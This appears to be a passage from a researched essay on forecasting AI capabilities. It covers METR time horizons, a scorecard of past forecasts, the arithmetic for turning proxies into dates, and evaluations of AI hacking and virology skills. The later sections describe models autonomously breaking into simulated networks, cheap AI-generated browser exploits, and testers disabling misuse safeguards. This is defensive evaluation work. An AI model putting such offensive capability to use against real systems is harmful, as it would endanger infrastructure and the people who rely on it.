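In November the same group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's own models had given less than a 4% chance to a multiplier that high by November. However, METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low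 end there would be little discrepancy with the group's models.

Nine months earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded AI's contribution to software research as behind pace. The scenario can therefore look slow or fast depending on which of its numbers is graded and when. The graders also wrote the scenario, though they have published their mistakes as well as their successes.

### Extending METR's trend

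METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. At that rate, the horizon would have been about three hours in February 2026 and seven hours in November. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 12 hours, and even the low end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found a horizon of 27 hours, nearly four times the extrapolated figure, though they used new tasks.

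A shorter trend would have given a more accurate forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), put the doubling time during 2025 at about 135 days. Starting from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025, this gives about 23 hours in November 2026. Long trends are less sensitive to errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people, but the long trend was less accurate here because growth had sped up.

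Greenblatt's post also describes an error in the other direction. Arguments for very fast progress in 2025 had seemed fairly good, and such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. It could still come in 2027, and a slowdown in the last few months would barely affect a trend fitted to a longer period.

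Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who are known for expecting fast progress, assumed slower growth than this. They had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, but in April Kokotajlo cut it to four months and Lifland to 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Recent growth looked faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

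Seven weeks later Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. To reach 100 hours by the end of the year from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the horizon would have to double about every 3.3 months. The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself, but she also relied on what agents had done outside the test, including moving a large computer game to a new platform.

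METR's November figure of 27 hours doesn't clearly show that Cotra was right in January and wrong in March, because METR changed how it measured horizons several times after her first forecast. It introduced a new set of tasks two weeks after that forecast and corrected its statistics in March. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and Cotra's median and nearly all of her range are above 16 hours. The November figure comes from yet another set of tasks.

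Nobody has published a conversion between the old and new sets of tasks. If the new tasks are twice as hard for AI as old tasks that take people equally long, a horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to 54 hours on the old ones. The January forecast would then be far too low, with the result outside its central range, and the March forecast would be too high. If the new tasks are about four times as hard, the March forecast would be right.

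METR found that reasonable alternatives to its usual statistical curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A model reported at 24 hours, Cotra's median forecast, could therefore come out at about 16 hours, close to her 20th percentile.

Another problem with the March forecast is that it is conditional. Cotra doubted METR could build tasks long enough to measure the horizon she had in mind, so she forecast what METR would find if it could. A future forecaster could avoid some of this trouble by naming the task set, the curve and the date, and by saying how to treat the forecast if METR replaces any of them.

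### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Date made | Predicted value | Actual value | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's seven-month trend extended | March 2025 | About 7 hours in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks | Too slow |
| 50% horizon, fast case in Greenblatt | 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | Too fast |
| 80% horizon, most forecasters in Todd | Not given | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 | Too slow |
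| 50% horizon, Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks | Unclear |
| 50% horizon, Cotra | March 2026 | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks | Unclear |
| FrontierMath, Todd | Second half of 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd | Second half of 2025 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
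| SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Famous open mathematics problem, AI researchers | December 2024 | Solved about 2054 | Apparently solved September 2026, not yet formally validated | Probably too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, superforecasters | Not given | $90 billion by end of 2026 | About $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| OpenAI revenue, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
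| Largest AI company's revenue, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $38 billion in September 2026 | $65–71 billion | Too slow |
| Leading AI companies' revenue, Todd | Not given | $225 billion by end of 2026 | About $131 billion so far, for two companies | Probably too fast |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, most forecasters in Todd | 2025 | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |

Including the probable cases, nine of the 14 forecasts were too slow and three were too fast. Most of the slow ones missed the same acceleration, so the 14 forecasts are not independent tests. A forecaster who already uses the faster trend has corrected for the main error. If she also moves all her dates earlier, she is assuming that progress will speed up again, which she can't infer from this record.

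### Predicting use

Most of these forecasts are about a proxy for capability, but the row on work tasks is about diffusion. The error in that row was small in absolute terms, at 1.7 percentage points. Todd's longer-range forecast of 12% by 2027 could still be right.

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They predicted the economy better than they predicted the models, although AI's economic effects supposedly depend on what the models can do. Someone who had known in 2025 how good the 2026 models would be might have forecast employment less accurately, by expecting changes that have not happened yet.

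Revenue depends on both capability and diffusion, and forecasters usually underestimated it. In the survey where they overestimated SWE-bench performance, they expected only about half the revenue that the leading companies earned in 2025.

### Testing one proxy against another

Researchers have tested exposure scores against AI use across hundreds of occupations. No one seems to have run a comparable test of whether time horizons or benchmark indices predict later revenue, adoption or automation rates, and such a test would have to rely on data from very few dates.

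Horizons and revenue have both grown exponentially since 2023, so they would be closely correlated even if neither affected the other. Checking whether revenue jumps shortly after horizons do would be more informative than the correlation itself. In one promising case, Opus 4.6 more than doubled the longest measured horizon in February 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion that month to $47 billion in May, but a single case could be a coincidence.

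There is even less evidence on how forecasts from automation rates turned out. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would also grow almost sixfold in nine months. But this comparison uses only two dates, and the test's set-up changed between them.

The evidence that one capability test predicts another is somewhat better. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks generated for individual occupations and compares them with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, finding an average rank correlation of 0.67. The new benchmarks usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant. However, in every major group of occupations, people used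 Claude for a smaller share of tasks than the exposure ratings implied.

The ECI is also hard to check against real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores, so the pass rate can't show whether a higher score means a model is closer to passing.

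The ECI and the time horizon show progress speeding up at roughly the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, dates the change to March 2024 and finds progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. It also relates the index to time horizons, but calls such interpretations fairly speculative. Converting an ECI score into hours does not give a forecaster a second measurement.

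In August, Lifland and colleagues used three proxies to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The proxies were time horizon, revenue, and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the engineers. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But they used each proxy only to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better software, the milestone would require. The rest of the model was the same, which accounts for some of the agreement. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led them to bring their forecasts forward considerably.

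### Which proxy suits which question

No proxy has the best record on every question, and the ranking below is a judgement based on rather uneven evidence.

| Question | Proxies, from most to least useful |
|---|---|
| Where will AI spread first? | Exposure scores, usage logs, remote-work share, time horizon, revenue |
| How fast is capability growing? | Time horizon, ECI, single benchmarks, revenue |
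| How fast is use growing? | Surveys of workers, revenue, usage logs |
| How far can AI go now? | Automation rate, remote-work share, exposure scores, time horizon, revenue |

Exposure scores rank first among the proxies for where AI will spread because they have passed the most tests, at least for predicting the order in which occupations adopt it. Usage logs are more direct, but each covers only one company's customers. The remote-work share does little more than separate desk jobs from physical ones. Time horizons in different fields are weak evidence of which kinds of work AI will do first, and total revenue provides almost no evidence of this.

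The time horizon's advantage for forecasting the speed of capability growth is its robust growth rate. The forecasts that failed did so mostly because people assumed an old rate would continue. The ECI draws on more tests, but its units are less natural. Single benchmarks can go from hard to nearly solved within a year, as FrontierMath did, and then can't measure further progress. Revenue reflects prices, sales and the number of customers as well as capability.

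Those same features make revenue more useful for measuring how fast use is growing. A survey that asks workers the same question every few months is still better, because revenue measures customers' spending rather than how many people use AI or what they use it for.

Every proxy has a poor record of forecasting how far AI can go. The automation rate ranks first because people compare finished work with a professional's, but it covers only self-contained freelance projects. The remote-work share is a loose upper limit, and driverless taxis already do work outside it. Exposure scores include tasks that AI can speed up but not finish. The time horizon ranks first on speed but low here, because its level can differ more than tenfold between a benchmark and real work. Revenue shows only that customers found some of the work worth buying.

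## How an error in the proxy becomes an error in the date

A forecaster needs three numbers to turn a steadily growing proxy into a date: its current value x, the threshold T at which she thinks the danger begins, and the doubling time d. After t months the proxy will have grown to x · 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives the wait:

wait = d · log₂(T/x)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose she thinks an AI could shut down the power grid once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 167 hours. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 was 27 hours, so 2.6 doublings remain. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait is about 9.5 months, until September 2027. At the seven-month doubling time of METR's original trend, it is about 18 months, until mid-2028.

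### What each error does to the wait

If the proxy overstates real ability by a factor of k, the true value today is x/k, and the forecaster has left out log₂(k) doublings. The true date is d · log₂(k) later than her forecast, whatever threshold she chose. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on OpenAI's own work would add five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate, moving the date to early 2029. This only illustrates the method, because Naam's ratio is for 80% success and the 27 hours is for 50%. The 12-fold gap at 50% success, from the rough calculation with OpenAI's figures, would add 13 months.

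An error in the measured level of capability shifts the forecast date less when growth is fast. If a proxy overstates the horizon tenfold, the forecast date is 23 months too early if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 12 months too early if it doubles every 3.6 months.

An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so it shifts the date a little when the threshold is close and a lot when it is far away. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in the human task times could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10%. For the 167-hour threshold, the error in horizons would shift the date by 4.3 months and the error in doubling time by less than one. The two errors would shift the date equally only after about 12 doublings, when AI could do tasks that take a person 55 years.

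That 10% covers only errors in the human times. The choice of models and tasks adds uncertainty. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. Across that interval, 2.6 doublings would take 9 to 14 months. The growth rate may also change after the forecast, and an interval fitted to past data doesn't account for that.

Errors in level and growth make each other worse. Suppose horizons on real work are 12 times shorter than on benchmarks and double every five months instead of every 3.6. The slower growth alone would add 3.7 months to the wait, and the 12-fold gap alone would add 12.9. Together they would add almost 22 months, more than their sum of 16.6, because the gap takes longer to close at the slower rate.

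### Four proxies side by side

A success rate can't double past 100%, so a forecast can extrapolate the odds of success instead. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent went from six successes in 240 projects (odds of 1 to 39) to 38 (odds of 1 to 5.3). According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, this took eight months, so the odds doubled about every 2.8 months. At that pace, the best agent would reach a 50% success rate (even odds) after 2.4 more doublings, in about seven months, and 90% (odds of 9 to 1) in about 16 months. This is the same as drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates.

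Two points are a very weak basis for a curve. An agent that completes six of 240 projects could have a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The curve reaches 90% after 11 months if the true rate was 1%, and after 24 months if it was 5%. A straight line fits two points as well as a logistic curve, but it takes 45 months to reach 90%.

The Center for AI Safety has published one useful result in between, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February and succeeded on ten projects (4.17%). The best agent's odds of success rose 1.7-fold from the first result to this one, then 4.3-fold with the next group of models, which the Center ran in its improved set-up. If much of the later rise came from the new set-up, the fitted curve is too steep, because switching to better tools raises the score only once.

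For revenue, the forecaster might choose a threshold of $2 trillion a year, about 2% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year in July 2026. That would reach $2 trillion in 2.7 years if it tripled every year, or in 1.3 years if it grew tenfold every year. Starting the calculation from the latest total of $131 billion changes either date by about two months at most.

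| Proxy | Threshold | Assumed growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 167 hours | Doubles every 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| Time horizon | 167 hours | Doubles every seven months | Mid-2028 |
| Time horizon, if overstated 33-fold | 167 hours | Doubles every 3.6 months | Early 2029 |
| Automation rate | 50% of projects | Odds double every 2.8 months | Early 2027 |
| Automation rate | 90% of projects | Odds double every 2.8 months | Late 2027 |
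| Revenue | $2 trillion a year | Tenfold a year | Late 2027 |
| Revenue | $2 trillion a year | Threefold a year | Spring 2029 |
| Exposure score | None | None | No date |

The forecaster cannot get a date from the exposure score because the score has no growth rate. She could use the grid operator's score of 0.5 as x, but she would have nothing to use as d.

The other dates are for different events, so they don't contradict one another even though they span more than two years. An AI could complete half of all freelance projects and still be unable to attack a power grid, or the other way round.

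### Choosing the threshold

The forecaster chose all these thresholds herself, and none of the proxies indicates which value corresponds to an attack on the grid. In the formula, either setting T too low by a factor of two or overstating x by a factor of two makes the forecast one doubling time too early. METR can reduce the error in x by running more tests, but testing models does not reduce the error in T. After METR added long tasks in January, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

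People have proposed very different thresholds even for software, where the data are best. Cotra suggested that 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size, while others have used 125 working years as the threshold for an AI that can automate coding. If AI's 50% horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 80 hours in less than six months and 125 working years in almost four years.

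The choice of threshold can matter more than the shape of the trend. Using models up to GPT-5.2, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated when the 50% horizon would reach one month. Its central estimates were September 2028 if growth stays exponential, January 2028 on a power-law curve and November 2027 on a quadratic one, in which growth speeds up. These dates span ten months, while raising the threshold from one month to 125 years delays them by 25 to 46 months, depending on the shape. The shape matters more at the higher threshold, where the three dates run from December 2029 to July 2032. A fourth curve, which levels off, fits the data about equally well and almost never reaches either threshold.

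A threshold also has to include a success rate. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so requiring 80% success would add seven to nine months to the forecast at the current pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of finishing a task halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. If so, the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and requiring 99% success would add 22 months.

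"80% success at month-long tasks" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one picked at random from all tasks of that length. Assuming exponential growth, the reanalysis gives February 2029 for the first meaning and October 2030 for the second, which is later because some tasks are much harder than average and pull the success rate down. The second meaning is usually the one that matters in practice, but its date is disputed. A statistician who works with METR used the same definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis got horizons about ten times shorter. The statistician suspects that the reanalysis treated errors in METR's estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

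How the attack divides into steps can matter even more. In the earlier example, an attack would take one expert 500 hours. These are the waits from November 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months:

| What the attack requires of the AI | 50% horizon needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 separate ten-hour jobs, with a person to redo any that fail | 10 hours | None, passed about five months earlier |
| One 60-hour stretch of original thinking, with the rest easy | 60 hours | 4 months |
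| 500 hours of work that can't be divided | 500 hours | 15 months |
| 50 separate ten-hour jobs that must all succeed the first time | About 700 hours | 17 months |

In the last row, an even chance of completing all 50 jobs requires a 98.6% chance on each, or odds of about 72 to 1. If doubling a task's length halves the odds, a model with those odds on ten-hour jobs has a 50% horizon of about 700 hours. This extends METR's curve to success rates that METR has too little data to check, and it assumes that the jobs succeed or fail independently. Still, the first and last rows describe the same 50 jobs and differ only in whether a person can fix mistakes, which moves the date by almost two years.

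Hours of software work may also be the wrong unit for the attack. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* points out that horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude between tasks. On a set of simple computer-use tasks that took people about two minutes, people succeeded 73% of the time and the best AI systems then available a little over 40%. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read. METR found that horizons in visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. If an attacker's AI has to operate control-room software by looking at a screen and clicking, that difference would add 19 to 24 months to the forecast, assuming horizons in visual computer use double as fast as those in software. They may not, since Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics.

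The 167-hour threshold is also well beyond 30 hours, the point after which Nguyen and Fithian say the relation between length and difficulty may change. If difficulty rose twice as steeply with length after that point, the 9.5-month wait would become about 18 months. If it hardly rose at all, AI might reach 167 hours soon after reaching 30.

### The costs of being early and late

If the forecaster's date is too late, the power company may have no defences when the attack becomes possible. If it is too early, the company pays for defences before it needs them, and its managers may ignore her next warning.

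These costs are rarely equal. Suppose that each month without defences after the attack becomes possible costs $90 million in expected damage, and each month of having them too soon costs $10 million. Let p be the probability that the attack is already possible in a given month. Putting off the defences for that month saves $10 million with probability 1 − p and loses $90 million with probability p. The two balance when p is 10%:

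p = cost of a month too early / (cost of a month too early + cost of a month too late)

The company should therefore have its defences ready by the date when the probability reaches 10%. The forecaster's median date, when the probability reaches 50%, would be too late. The median would be the right date only if preparing too early were as bad as preparing too late.

Lost credibility is harder to price. If it adds $20 million to the cost of each month the defences are early, the break-even probability rises from 10% to 25%. The cost probably doesn't grow evenly by the month, since one conspicuous false alarm may cause most of the loss. Some early spending is useful whatever AI can do, because repairing the grid's software also protects it from human attackers. But money spent on defences against a particular AI system may be wasted if the AI that arrives works differently.

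### How a range changes the decision

Suppose the defences take a year to build, and in December 2026 the company asks the forecaster when to start. If she relies only on the time horizon and corrects it for the 33-fold gap, she will give early 2029 as the date, and the company will plan to start building in early 2028.

The other proxies make her less certain. The automation rate has risen quickly, and a return to tenfold growth would take revenue past her threshold in late 2027. She still thinks the corrected horizon is the best single guide, but she now gives the attack a 25% chance of becoming possible by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Her median has hardly moved, but the probability will pass 10% during 2027, so the company should start building immediately, more than a year sooner than under the single forecast. This holds even if the break-even probability is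 25%.

The usefulness of a better forecast depends on how long the defences take to build. If they took three years, they would not be ready by any date in the table of proxies, and the company should start now whether the horizon doubles every 3.6 months or every seven. If they took two weeks, the company could wait and keep testing new models. A more precise forecast is most useful when the build time is between these extremes and a few months' difference in the date changes when the work should start.

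A range also allows the company to spend in stages. It could pay for planning and staff now and put off ordering expensive equipment until it has more evidence. The fitted curve puts the automation rate at 50% in early 2027. If the rate is still near 20% by the summer, the forecaster can move some of her probability to later years before the company orders the equipment.

She shouldn't use the earliest and latest dates in the table as her range, because the true date could easily fall outside it. All the dates assume that growth continues at a constant rate, and all depend on thresholds she chose. The proxies also share some errors, since the same new models raise the time horizon, the automation rate and revenue. Nor should she make the range so wide that it can't be wrong. A range of 2027 to 2040 would give the company no reason to start in one year rather than another. A forecast of a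 25% chance by the end of 2027 would give it one, and if she makes many forecasts at 25%, others can check whether about a quarter of them come true.

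## Forecasting cyber and biological capabilities

Economic proxies are a poor guide to the capabilities that could do the most damage. They weight a task by how many people do it, how much those people earn or how much customers will pay for it. Very few people have jobs breaking into control systems or working with dangerous viruses, and surveys miss the criminals who would do such work.

Suppose a country has 160 million workers, of whom 1,000 are research cryptographers, who study the mathematics that keeps data secret. If AI learned to do all their work, the share of jobs it could perform would rise by 0.0006 percentage points. If jobs were weighted by pay and cryptographers earned five times the average wage, the rise would still be only about 0.003 points, too small to notice in any estimate.

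### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

Something close to this example has already happened. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still decided to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as planned.

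Economic proxies gave no warning of this. The unreleased models had generated no revenue, and there are too few cryptographers for a change in their work to affect employment data. METR's method would also have been hard to apply, because nobody is known to have made these discoveries before, so there were no human completion times to measure. The closest proxy was probably performance in mathematics, where forecasters have made some of their largest errors.

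Direct tests gave some warning. In July, Anthropic described improved attacks that its researchers had found with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. These results showed that AI could advance code-breaking, but not how soon it would reach cryptography in everyday use.

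The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. This seems sensible, but outsiders then can't use the case to check a forecast that gives a date, because they don't know when AI first had the ability.

### Time horizons on security tasks

Ordinary security work is easier to track because researchers can time people doing the tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports horizons at 80% success, including 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

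Two other estimates come from outside government. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five security benchmarks, and The Decoder describes a later Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Security | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, for the period since late 2024 | Security | 4.7 months |
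| Lyptus, for the period since 2019 | Security | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, for the period since 2024 | Security | 5.7 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months |

Security horizons have grown almost as fast as software horizons. If a threshold is three doublings away, the wait is about 13 months on METR's software trend, 14 on AISI's February estimate and 17 on Lyptus's recent one. Using the software trend to forecast security capabilities therefore changes the wait by a few months at most. AISI's revision of its estimate made a bigger difference, since the same wait would have been 24 months at the rate it calculated in November 2025. Leaving any single model out of the February estimate still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

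The estimates agree much less on how long the horizons are. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes in June 2025. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives about 18 minutes, but Lyptus measured 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, a model released that month. The two studies used different tasks and set-ups.

The horizon also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is almost 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling rate. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it warns that this understates what they can do. Well-funded criminals have no reason to keep to that limit, so a forecast based on the capped horizon will tend to predict capabilities later than they arrive.

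Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

A test that is nearly too easy can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI found that people had underrated Mythos Preview partly for this reason. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare it with GPT-5.5, although the version of Mythos Preview released in April was much better at developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw). Some of the tests had also used an earlier, weaker version.

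### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must work its way through. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and faces no defenders. In the May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

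By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy. The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses in it, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planned way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

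This kind of test helps with the threshold because AISI has watched a model break into such a network, so forecasters no longer have to estimate how many hours of software work that corresponds to. The test provides little information about growth, since the score went from zero to 100% from one model to another. Twelve successes in a row are also consistent with a true success rate of about 80%.

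The result may not carry over to a well-defended company. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, so the public version would probably refuse much of this work. Treating the December result as the date when real companies became easy targets would put that date too early. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should make its tests more like attacks on a well-defended company.

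### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The important date for misuse may therefore be when an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of skill. Forecasters often estimate this date by adding a lag to the date for closed models.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months behind on its general index, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the overall lag at about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on security tasks at six to seven months in October. If security horizons double every 4.7 months, a three-month lag means that closed models' horizon is about 1.6 times as long as that of open-weight models, and a lag of six to seven months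 means it is 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. Someone who applied the overall lag to hacking would expect a downloadable model with dangerous hacking skills about three months too early.

The difference between the two lags is less certain than it appears, partly because they cover different months and different leading models. Raschka's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came out a week after Epoch AI published its security figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found a lag of only four months on short security tasks, the same as Epoch AI's overall figure, but almost seven months on The Last Ones. Open-weight models may have more trouble sustaining a long attack than using the individual skills involved, though AISI considers the evidence from its ranges weaker because it has so few of them.

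In a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, the gap between K3 and the leading models depended heavily on the measure used. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step network on average, about 60% as far as the leading American models, which reached step 28.5. But K3 finished the attack in only one of ten attempts, about a sixth of the success rate of the strongest closed models, which finished in six or seven.

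Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Developers can also widen the lag on purpose. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A general index would not show this drop, because the model can be just as good at everything else.

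However, the filter's effect was modest. It cut the odds of success by slightly more than half, from about 9.5 to 1 to 4.3 to 1. The previous model scored 33%, or odds of about 1 to 2, so the new model's odds with the filter were still almost nine times as high. Measured in log-odds, the filter undid about a quarter of the improvement over the previous model.

Most of the skill survived, which fits AISI's suggestion, cited in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, general proxies should track cyber capability fairly well over the long run, even if they are off by a few months for a particular model.

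GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would put an open-weight model of similar skill at roughly May or June 2027. AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in April, and the same doubt applies to the jump on Zero Energy.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

A model can pass these tests without anyone being harmed. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

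Attackers may have gained from AI even though the share of flaws they exploited held steady. The number of exploited flaws about doubled too, from roughly 700 or fewer the year before to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). If defenders had found all the extra flaws and attackers had carried on as before, the share would have fallen to around 0.7%. Other explanations are possible, since a longer public list of flaws gives attackers more to choose from even if they never use AI, and security firms may have become better at noticing attacks.

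Nor does the number of exploited flaws measure damage, since one flaw may affect a single company and another may affect millions of people.

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers asked experts how many attacks each group of attackers would attempt in a year with AI help. Some expected many more attacks because AI speeds up the slowest technical stages. Others thought the risk of detection would still hold attackers back, since every extra attempt gives defenders another chance to identify them. The experts agreed moderately well about weaker models but disagreed sharply about the most capable ones, which are usually the focus of safety forecasts.

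In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale, but thinks it is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. With exploits this cheap, a lack of technical skill is becoming a less likely explanation if attacks remain rarer than capability tests would suggest. Because attackers need more than skill, forecasts based on capability tests tend to predict harm too early, while estimates based on attack counts tend to put the arrival of the capability too late.

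### A virology test

In biology, forecasters have had to rely mostly on tests of knowledge. One of the hardest is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its developers reported in 2025 that expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on this test. Most of the experts expected this only after 2030. When the institute had o3 tested against teams of virologists, the model appeared to have reached the milestone already, in April 2025. Most of the experts' forecasts were thus more than five years too late,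 a larger error than Benjamin Todd's on FrontierMath.

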